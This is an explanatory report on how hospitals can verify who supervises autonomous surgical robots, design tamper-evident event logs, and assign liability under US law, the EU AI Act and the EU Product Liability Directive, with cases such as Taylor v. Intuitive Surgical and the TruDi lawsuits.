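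Another AI system may not give a dependable second opinion. STITCHES reported in October on software that narrates keyhole gallbladder operations. Better prompts made the narration sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

Cho and colleagues compared a plain outline of the bone with displays that added circles or arrows at possible mismatches. These markers changed how often and how long people looked at the important areas. They could therefore help a surgeon check a registration, but if the software misses a mismatch, the markers will draw attention elsewhere.

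In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and always let participants decline to answer. With AI available, hardly anyone declined, and participants were right about a third as often as those without it, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

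Most of these participants had no expertise in the subject, and surgeons already have strong reasons to avoid mistakes. But surgeons may also feel pressure to agree with an AI system. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that doctors who disagree with one could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The value of an easy way to say "I don't know" still carries over to surgery, so an approval screen that offers only "yes" and "no" should have a third button that pauses the robot and calls a colleague.

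Practising takeovers has the best results measured with surgical teams, although the drills covered emergencies, not a robot's wrong decisions. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations in which teams had to switch from robotic prostate removal to open surgery. The time to convert fell by 55.2 per cent, and slower conversions tended to involve more errors. After the first simulation, the team also clarified everyone's role and rearranged the room, so repetition alone may not explain the improvement. In a second programme, drills in detaching the robot reduced mistakes and helped surgeons decide faster.

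These drills begin with an emergency that everyone recognises, but a supervisor of an autonomous robot first has to notice the emergency. The simulations should therefore include silent failures. The hospital could record whether each surgeon noticed, how long they took and whether they could finish the step by hand.

A fingerprint reader can't supply any of this information. If the accept button in Morais and colleagues' experiment had included one, it could have correctly identified the surgeon behind each of the 43 wrong acceptances. Verifying identity doesn't measure the quality of supervision, but it can help enforce a standard for it. If a hospital requires anyone supervising the robot to have passed the simulator test, the log-in can look up the result and keep the autonomous function locked for anyone who has not passed.

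## Meeting the rules and keeping a record of who or what acted

A hospital that requires surgeons to pass a simulator test before they supervise a robot is setting its own standard. US regulators largely leave that decision to hospitals. The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to assign competent people to supervise, but not before August 2028 for medical devices. To reconstruct who or what moved the instruments, a hospital will need a fuller record than the Act requires.

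### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA released draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the news page of its device centre. Medmarc, which insures device makers, thinks it is the centre's first formal guidance on the subject. Surgeons in Sacramento had used a robot in a hip replacement as early as 1992.

In draft guidance, the FDA sets out what it wants manufacturers to submit before they sell a surgical robot in the United States. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page draft covers subjects including delay, control of the instruments' position, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training.

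The draft applies to teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, although the FDA notes that some of the advice may be relevant to them. According to Medmarc, the draft counts any console outside the patient's operating room as remote, even one in the room next door. Operator checks are most useful in these excluded cases, because colleagues at the bedside cannot see who is at a remote console and an autonomous step needs a reliable record of who approved it.

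Neither Kelly nor Medmarc mentions a requirement to verify the surgeon's identity. The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance for medical devices comes closer to one. The agency revised it in February 2026, mainly to match new quality management rules. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes controls that allow only authorised users or systems to use or change a device's functions. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* adds that the FDA recommends authentication and event logging but does not mandate specific technical measures.

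A manufacturer could therefore choose a password, a badge or a fingerprint. The FDA also labels the general guidance "nonbinding recommendations". A hospital should not assume that an FDA-cleared robot requires each surgeon to log in separately, let alone with a biometric.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with the agency's other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The request for alignment is reasonable, since two guidance documents covering the same login could conflict. Limiting the requirements is riskier for hospitals, which cannot easily add security to a console that the manufacturer built without it.

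Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has put surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Until a final version appears, the draft is useful mainly as a list of questions for suppliers.

### What a label can and cannot enforce

Labels on existing robots cannot prevent untrained physicians from using them, so that is left to the hospital. For example, the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, is labeled for "trained physicians in an operating room environment", according to Innolitics' *K251426*, a copy of the FDA's data.

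When the FDA authorised a surgical robot from the US company Virtual Incision in February 2024, it required testing to show that the controls and displays support safe use. It also required the label to list the procedures for which the company had shown the robot to be safe, according to Innolitics' *DEN230025*. A hospital could load such a list into its scheduling software and flag any booking for a procedure that isn't on it. The flag should prompt a question rather than block the operation, because US doctors may legally use a device for purposes not on its label.

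This freedom reflects how US law divides responsibility. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a robot, states license doctors, and hospitals grant privileges. A 2015 discussion paper posted by FDAnews similarly separates the device's performance from the operating team's work. The accuracy of a fingerprint reader built into a robot is a matter for the manufacturer and the FDA, but the hospital decides which surgeons the reader should admit.

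For remote surgery, the login system would also have to check the surgeon's licence against the patient's location, because a fingerprint match does not show where the surgeon is licensed. A surgeon in Texas who operates on a patient in Ohio, for example, generally needs permission to practise in Ohio.

HIPAA's security rules also require hospitals to assign a unique identifier to each user of a system that holds electronic patient information, and to record activity on that system. If a robot stores patient information, a shared account for the whole surgical team would be hard to defend, even if the FDA had no objection to the console.

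### The workshop on remote and autonomous robots

The FDA held a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 about the robots its draft did not cover. According to its announcement, the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to discuss their experience so that it could better weigh the benefits and risks. Medmarc described a programme that included terminology, technical questions and future policy. RAPS reported that the workshop focused on both the safety and the promise of these robots.

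The workshop was a forum for discussion and set no requirements. Terminology matters because a manufacturer and a hospital can disagree about whether the same robot is autonomous, as the conflicting gradings of bone milling show. That classification would determine whether a rule that applied only to "autonomous" robots covered the robot.

Despite the lack of special guidance, the FDA has already cleared robots that mill bone and cut prostate tissue by themselves. But its device classes suit products with fixed functions better than robots that combine hardware with AI, according to a white paper from SAGES, a US society of surgeons.

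Professional groups have moved faster on remote surgery. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, 2026) reports an international consensus that surgeons can offer it safely and effectively if the identified safeguards are in place. The recommendations are expert opinion, and a hospital would have to set up the safeguards itself.

Under Executive Order 14434, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Both terms appear on the FDA's website during the change, so a search for new rules should include both. The new name does not mean that a device has become more capable.

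### Three duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the AI is the device or one of its safety components, and if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. A robot that decides where to place a clip would probably meet both conditions. Ordinary teleoperation may not involve AI, since the software only uses fixed calculations to convert hand movements into instrument movements.

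Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the product's performance after sale and monitor its use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the match. A fingerprint check that confirms a surgeon's claimed identity is not in that category, so a robot's log could satisfy Article 12 without naming the surgeon who approved a cut.

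**Article 14** requires manufacturers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and halt it "in a safe state". For a surgical robot, the manufacturer would have to work out what a safe state is when the robot's jaws are holding an artery.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires a design that helps supervisors remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since a warning on the approval screen might satisfy the article's wording without helping surgeons catch more errors.

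**Article 26** applies to the hospital, which the Act calls a deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. A junior doctor who understands the robot but does not feel able to stop a senior surgeon's operation would lack the authority. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

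An operator check could help a hospital comply with Article 26 by showing that the person it assigned to supervise was the one who logged in. The hospital would need other evidence that the person is competent, such as the simulator test.

Amendments passed in 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Robots sold before the duties take effect will generally be exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys one in 2027 should therefore put the logging and oversight it wants into the contract.

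The duties could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these three articles would not apply directly. If lawmakers agree, manufacturers would have to look for equivalent duties in the EU's rules on medical devices.

### What to record

A useful record would let an investigator find out who or what was moving the instruments at any second of the operation, and with whose permission. A list of logins is not enough, because two surgeons can be logged in at two consoles while only one has control.

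| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Person | The account, the method and time of the last identity check, and whether anyone has left the console since |
| Control mode | Manual, autonomous, paused or stopped, and which console is connected |
| Plan and software | A hash of the plan and the version of the software that produced it |
| Approval | Who answered, what image they saw, what limits they set and when the approval lapses; refusals as well as approvals |
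| Alarm | What set it off, who received it and what they did |
| Handover | Who offered control, who accepted and when the connection changed |
| Takeover | Whether the surgeon or the robot started it, and when the first manual movement followed |

A log that records only approvals cannot show whether a surgeon ever refuses the robot's proposals. Refusals are easy to leave out because the robot does nothing after them. If a surgeon has approved 4,000 proposals and refused none, the hospital should find out whether the proposals were all good or the surgeon has stopped checking them.

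The software version matters because a manufacturer can change how a robot behaves after a hospital buys it. SAGES notes that the FDA has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a company make certain software changes that the agency agreed to in advance. Without the version number, an investigator could test the current software and miss a fault that an update had removed.

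The sample below continues the gallbladder operation in which the attending surgeon approved the first clip. All the details are invented.

| Line | Time | Event | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40:02 | Trainee at console B offers control to the attending at console A | Trainee, manual |
| 2 | 10:40:07 | Attending passes fingerprint check; privileges cover the procedure and automatic clipping | Trainee, manual |
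| 3 | 10:40:09 | Attending accepts; console B disconnects | Attending, manual |
| 4 | 10:41:40 | Robot proposes first clip on left tube; plan 9C41…7E20, software 4.2 | Instruments held still |
| 5 | 10:42:05 | Attending approves the plan by fingerprint | Instruments held still |
| 6 | 10:42:08 | Robot begins to move | Robot; attending supervising |
| 7 | 10:42:19 | Robot corrects its path within the approved limits | Robot; attending supervising |
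| 8 | 10:42:31 | Clip closes 1 mm from the proposed position | Robot; attending supervising |
| 9 | 10:42:40 | Alarm: blood hides the duct; robot stops | Instruments held still |
| 10 | 10:42:43 | Attending takes over and makes first manual movement | Attending, manual |

The trainee keeps control until line 3, when the attending has passed the check and accepted control. If the fingerprint reader had rejected the attending, the patient would still have had a surgeon at the controls. Without line 3, an investigator would know that both surgeons had logged in but not which of them was operating at 10:41.

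The attending took three seconds to respond to the alarm (lines 9 and 10). This interval doesn't measure how long they took to notice the bleeding, which may have begun before the software detected it. An investigator would need the video to find out when the blood first appeared.

### One clock

The console, the robot, the video recorder and the anaesthetic monitor may each have their own clock. If the console's clock ran five seconds behind the robot's, the console would record the takeover at 10:42:38, two seconds before the robot's alarm, and the attending would seem to have interrupted a robot that was working normally.

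Computers can correct for this by exchanging messages. The console notes the time t₀ when it sends a message and t₃ when the reply arrives. The robot notes the time t₁ when it receives the message and t₂ when it replies. The robot's clock is then ahead of the console's by approximately

[(t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₃)] / 2

Suppose the console sends the message at 0 milliseconds and receives the reply at 130, while the robot's clock reads 5,060 on receipt and 5,070 on reply. By the formula, the robot's clock is 5,000 milliseconds ahead of the console's. The messages spent a total of 120 milliseconds on the network. The formula assumes that each direction took half of that, so the estimate could be wrong by up to 60 milliseconds if the times were unequal.

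An error of that size hardly matters for a handover. It could matter in remote surgery if investigators want to know whether a stop command left the console before the scissors closed. The log should therefore keep the original times from both machines and the estimated difference, instead of only a corrected time.

### Protecting the record from changes

Hashes can protect a whole log in much the same way as they protect one plan. The software calculates the hash of each line from the line itself and the hash before it:

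hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new line, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the function that produces each hash. If someone later changes "Trainee" to "Attending" in line 1, the first hash no longer matches, and neither do the nine that follow.

Anyone who controls the whole log can still change line 1 and recalculate all ten hashes, or delete the last two lines and leave a shorter log that looks intact. To prevent this, the system should send the final hash to somebody else as soon as the operation ends. The hospital could store it in the patient's record while the manufacturer keeps its own copy. Changing the log without detection would then require changing both copies.

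Hashes protect log entries from undetected changes, even when the entries are wrong. If the trainee used the attending's account, the hash chain would preserve the wrong name. When staff discover such a mistake, they should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place.

### Who holds the data

The manufacturer often holds the most detailed data, as Intuitive does for the da Vinci. After an injury, the hospital may have to get evidence about the robot from the manufacturer, which could be a defendant in the same case.

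A manufacturer has good reason to keep the data because it can compare thousands of operations and find faults that no single hospital would notice. But the manufacturer and the hospital both have an interest in the outcome of an investigation, so neither should hold the only copy.

Under the AI Act, the manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control, so who keeps a log depends on where the robot stores it. The Act's six-month minimum is too short for a patient who, like David Antoon, asks for the full records more than a year later. A hospital should keep the event log for as long as the rest of the patient's record. The log takes up little space, so cost is a poor reason to delete it, although the video and full movement data are much larger.

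The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products, which can include medical devices, a right to the data those products generate, if the manufacturer can readily obtain it. A hospital could use this right to request a robot's logs, though the right may not cover conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from them. In the United States, access depends largely on the contract with the manufacturer, or on the courts once someone has sued.

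A purchase contract should therefore specify which data the hospital receives and how soon, and require a format the hospital can read without the manufacturer's software. The hospital should test this before the first operation by asking for the complete log of a practice session. If the manufacturer takes three weeks to supply it, the hospital should expect a similar delay after an injury.

### Could an operator signature serve as evidence?

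In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues expected recorded movements to be only circumstantial evidence of who had operated the robot. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the software accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one, and on what other evidence suggests that someone else took over.

Suppose the software reports a mismatch in 5 per cent of the named surgeon's operations and 80 per cent of a colleague's (invented figures). A mismatch is then 16 times as likely if the colleague operated. If the other evidence made it equally likely that either surgeon had operated, a mismatch would raise the probability of substitution from 50 to 94 per cent. But if investigators had no other reason for suspicion, and substitution happened in one operation in 1,000, a mismatch would raise the probability from 0.1 to only about 1.6 per cent.

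Nobody has measured these rates in real operations. This would be a serious obstacle in US federal courts. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence consider whether anyone has tested the method and what its known error rate is.

The comparison also needs recordings known to be of the named surgeon, preferably from around the same date, because surgeons' movements change with practice. Lawsuits usually follow operations that went badly, and bleeding or scar tissue could make the right surgeon move unusually. The software may therefore be most likely to wrongly flag a substitution in the cases that reach court.

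A more promising use is looking for a change of operator within one operation, because the patient, robot and network stay largely the same, which rules out some other explanations for a difference in movement. If the log lists the attending as the operator throughout, but the movements change abruptly at 10:15 and change back at 10:50, an investigator would have reason to check the video and ask who was at the console. The cause might be innocent, such as the start of a harder step, so the software should compare those 35 minutes with the same step in the attending's other operations.

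## Assigning responsibility after harm

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and liability is the part of that duty that the law enforces. The surgeon, the hospital and the robot's maker can all be liable for the same injury, so knowing who was at the console is not enough to decide who should answer for it. A patient must prove something different against each of them.

### What a patient has to show

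| Party | Usual claim | What the patient has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Negligence | The surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon, and this caused the injury |
| Hospital | Its own negligence, or that of its employees | The hospital was careless about privileges, training or staffing, or an employee was negligent, and this caused the injury |
| Maker | Product liability | The robot had a defect or came with inadequate warnings, and this caused the injury |

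The details of negligence law vary between countries and, in the United States, between states. A bad result does not prove negligence, because competent surgeons sometimes injure a bile duct. The patient usually needs an expert to explain what a competent surgeon would have done. This is harder to explain when the surgeon was supervising a robot, because the profession has little settled practice for comparison. Nobody has established how many of a robot's mistakes a competent supervisor should catch.

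A hospital facing a claim will struggle to defend its controls if the identity log shows that the console accepted a surgeon who had no privileges for automatic clipping. The patient would still have to show that this affected the outcome, because a surgeon without those privileges may have operated well.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate with a da Vinci robot. According to the state Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), the surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations through an open incision but only two with the robot, both under a proctor. Taylor's was his first robotic operation without a proctor.

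Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It recommended choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and tilting them steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and three earlier operations of that kind, and the surgeon did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight.

During the operation, the surgeon found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum and switched to open surgery so that a colleague could repair it. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

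This surgeon would have passed both a biometric check and a check of his privileges. Harrison let surgeons use the robot alone after two supervised operations, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts at the trial said confidence takes 150 to 250 operations.

Taylor's side settled with the surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital before the trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. In 2017 the Supreme Court overturned that verdict and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

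Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who can then explain the risks. The court accepted the doctrine but held that a surgeon is not an intermediary between the maker and the hospital. Hospitals have their own duty to make sure their surgeons are competent, and they can't set sensible requirements for using a machine whose risks they don't know. Owens compares the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

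The court also changed the test for the warnings from negligence to strict liability. A jury therefore decides whether the warnings were adequate, rather than whether the company took reasonable care over them.

Taylor's side could still lose. The court approved an instruction on superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between a company's failure and the injury. The surgeon had received specific warnings and operated anyway, so a new jury could decide that his negligence was the superseding cause, even if Intuitive should also have warned the hospital.

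The dissenting judge, Madsen, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but argued that only the hospital could sue over it. Taylor's side had already settled its claim about how the hospital approved the surgeon. The majority answered that the warning exists to protect patients. Its view explains the hospital's role better, but it requires a patient to prove both that a proper warning would have led the hospital to set stricter rules and that those rules would have prevented the operation or its complications.

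MoFo, a US law firm critical of the ruling, called it an outlier that courts in other states were unlikely to follow. A hospital in any state can still act on it by asking the maker for all its warnings and training advice in writing, and making the relevant ones conditions on privileges. Scheduling software could then have flagged a patient with a body mass index of 39 who was booked for a surgeon's first unsupervised robotic operation.

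### TruDi: injuries without a proven cause

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations, but it does not move the instruments. A surgeon who relies on such software may do everything right and still injure the patient if the position on the screen is wrong.

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to TruDi. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. The agency has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Those dated between late 2021 and November 2025 describe injuries to at least ten people. Most allegedly involved the system giving surgeons incorrect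 information about where their instruments were.

The increase does not show that AI made the system more dangerous. Surgeons may have used TruDi more often after 2021, and nobody can calculate a rate without the number of operations. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in Acclarent's TruDi system contributed to an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One patient also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies both patients' allegations, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

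The same surgeon did both operations. In the first case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is accurate, the patient can argue that the software misled the surgeon, and the company can argue that a careful surgeon would have known where he was without it. By the end of 2024, Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi, so a jury might doubt his independence as a witness to the system's reliability.

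A recall gives patients better evidence of a defect than an adverse-event report does. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a fault in one software version that could show the tip of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. The agency listed the cause as a software design change, and the remedy was a new version. The record does not mention AI. The patients in the lawsuits had procedures that widen the sinus opening with a balloon, so the curette fault may be unrelated to their injuries.

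RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) describes a later recall of 1,198 units. The system might be less accurate than specified when hospitals combined certain versions of an instrument adapter and a patient tracker. Someone investigating an injury would therefore need to know which parts the hospital had connected as well as which software was running.

The identity of TruDi's maker is in dispute. Acclarent told the courts that it only distributed the device. The FDA's recall record lists Acclarent as the "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", but another company, Biosense Webster, originally applied for clearance. A hospital that adds a fingerprint reader from one company to a robot from another could create a similar dispute, so the purchase contract should state who is responsible for the combination.

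### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) would help with several of these problems in Europe. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly counts software as a product. A company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one, even if another company built it.

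The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once a patient has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a surgical robot, that could include its movement data and test results. Courts must also presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove:

- **Defect:** The company fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
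- **Causation:** The product is defective, and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- **Either or both:** The patient faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, still expect the directive to lead to more claims.

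Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under their control. The maker of a robot that worked well in 2027 could therefore be liable if an update in 2029 made it clip less accurately.

The directive also treats a surgeon's mistake differently than the Washington court did. If a defect and a surgeon's negligence both contributed to the injury, the maker owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of that from the surgeon or the hospital. The maker could still argue that the defect played no part in the injury.

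Two provisions matter especially for operator checks. Under the first, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. A company that sells a fingerprint reader as protection against unauthorised surgeons may have to explain why the reader accepted one, although a published false match rate would help to show that nobody was entitled to expect perfection. Under the second, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that writes its own software to lock the console during an operation could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

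Patients have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years. These deadlines are another reason to keep the robot's log much longer than the six months the AI Act requires.

### The start date and the countries that are late

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products first supplied or put into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". The date of sale determines which rules apply, so a robot that a hospital bought in 2025 will generally stay under the old rules even if it injures somebody in 2030.

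Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an earlier stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a business blog post. Because the directive does not apply directly, a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law until the new one takes effect.

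National laws will also differ in ways that affect robots. Most of the countries Freeman and colleagues describe will let a manufacturer avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not. A manufacturer could try this defence if a robot that learned from recordings of surgeons did something nobody had foreseen, so the same injury might lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

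The directive does not make it easier to prove that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for such rules to return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act sets rules for makers and hospitals, but it does not give an injured patient a right to compensation.

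### Could a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they understand and control it well enough. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator meets this condition. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so neither may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

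SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot, fits part of this description, because no programmer wrote a rule that sent its clip applier towards two tubes at once. Yet its developers could know that it would sometimes make mistakes without predicting that particular movement, because they had measured how often its planner chose the right task. A company that sells a robot with a known error rate is responsible for deciding that the rate is acceptable and for adding safeguards against the errors.

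This is the best reply to Matthias, and it works well for errors that testing can reveal, but less well for failures that no reasonable test would have found. In those cases, strict liability can provide the patient with compensation even if no one was at fault, but it does not establish blame. A patient may also want someone to admit a mistake, and in some cases nobody may have made one.

Another response is to design machines so that the gap does not arise. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The machine must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own responsibility for it.

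To respond to reasons, a clipping robot would have to stop, for example, when blood hides the duct, because a surgeon would have reason to stop then. A fingerprint on the approval helps trace responsibility by supplying a name, but the named surgeon must also understand what the robot can get wrong. Critics can fairly object that "meaningful human control" is vague enough for a company to claim it for any robot with a stop button. A hospital can make the term more precise by testing whether surgeons understand the robot's limits and can stop it in time.

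A more radical proposal is to make the robot itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons". Companies are already legal persons that can own money and pay damages. A robot with a similar status and its own insured fund could in principle compensate a patient without a long dispute about who was at fault.

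A robot with legal personhood could compensate a patient only if somebody gave it money. Compulsory insurance or a no-fault compensation scheme could pay the patient just as quickly without making the robot a legal person. Legal personhood could even leave patients worse off if a manufacturer put too little into the robot's fund and then told them to sue the robot. The Product Liability Directive takes the simpler approach of treating the robot as a product and holding companies and people responsible for it.

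### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that after an accident with an automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares the operator to this part because the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

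Lawton and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*. When a doctor has the final say on an AI system's recommendation, the doctor may do little more than check it for obvious mistakes, yet carry the legal liability for following it. The doctor may not know how the system reached its recommendation and has no control over how it works.

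Requiring a fingerprint for every approval could make it easier to blame the surgeon unfairly. After an injury, the log may contain thousands of measurements that only the manufacturer's engineers can interpret, and one line that anyone can understand, showing that the surgeon approved the robot's action. The manufacturer's lawyers would have an obvious reason to start with that line. The rest of the approval record may clear the surgeon, so hospitals should always keep the two together.

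Surgeons often accept the responsibility. Congdon quotes one in a focus group who said it ultimately falls on the surgeon's shoulders. This attitude protects patients, since a surgeon who expects to answer for the result has a reason to look closely. The surgeon also chose to use the robot, approved the step and could have pressed the stop button. If the law blamed only the maker, surgeons might approve steps out of habit even more often.

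A surgeon who is willing to accept responsibility still does not control the software. If the approval screen draws the clip in the wrong place, blaming the surgeon will not correct it, and the next surgeon will see the same false picture. Liability does more good when it falls on whoever could have prevented the error, which is sometimes but not always the surgeon.

How jurors would divide the blame is uncertain. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. When the system recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. The experiment used written stories about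 treatment choices rather than robots, but it suggests that overruling a robot may expose a surgeon to a legal risk that approving its action would not.

Blame may also be harder to assign because the work is shared. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) argues that as robots become more autonomous, the surgeon, the support staff and the robot will share performance and oversight, and the maker's role will grow along with the robot's. Some harm may come from how the parts interact, even if every party did its job competently. For example, a robot might track a duct correctly until a nurse cleans the camera in a way the software was not built to handle.

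Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on Incoterms, the standard terms international traders use to divide responsibility for goods in transit. A hospital and a maker could agree, for example, that the maker is responsible for the software's choice of tube and the hospital for the camera's condition. This would reduce arguments between them, but it should not determine the patient's compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit a maker's liability towards the injured person.

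### One wrong clip, three explanations

Suppose the attending surgeon in the gallbladder example approves a clip by fingerprint at 10:42:05. At 10:42:31 the robot closes the clip on the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct. The patient needs major surgery to repair the damage and sues the surgeon, the hospital and the robot's maker. The identity record is the same in all three versions of the case.

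| What went wrong | What the fingerprint shows | What decides fault |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was visibly wrong | The attending approved it at 10:42:05 | Whether a competent surgeon would have recognised the main duct on the image, and why the software proposed it |
| The software departed from a correct plan | The attending approved it at 10:42:05 | Why the robot left the approved limits |
| The robot turned towards the wrong duct two seconds before the clip closed | The attending approved the plan at 10:42:05 | Whether a competent surgeon would have stopped it in time, and why it turned |

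The worst case for the surgeon is a plan that was visibly wrong, where the saved image shows the proposed clip on the main duct with the surgeon's mark beside it. To judge the mistake fairly, experts should see the image among other images and without knowing the outcome, because the main duct will look obvious to anyone who knows about the injury.

If most of these experts also choose the wrong duct, the surgeon can argue that a competent colleague would have made the same mistake, although a court may still find a common error negligent. The maker would find it harder to call the approval a reliable safeguard, particularly since surgeons in the Morais experiment accepted most of the wrong suggestions they saw. The maker must also explain why its software proposed the main duct. The hospital may also be liable if it let the surgeon supervise without the simulator test it required.

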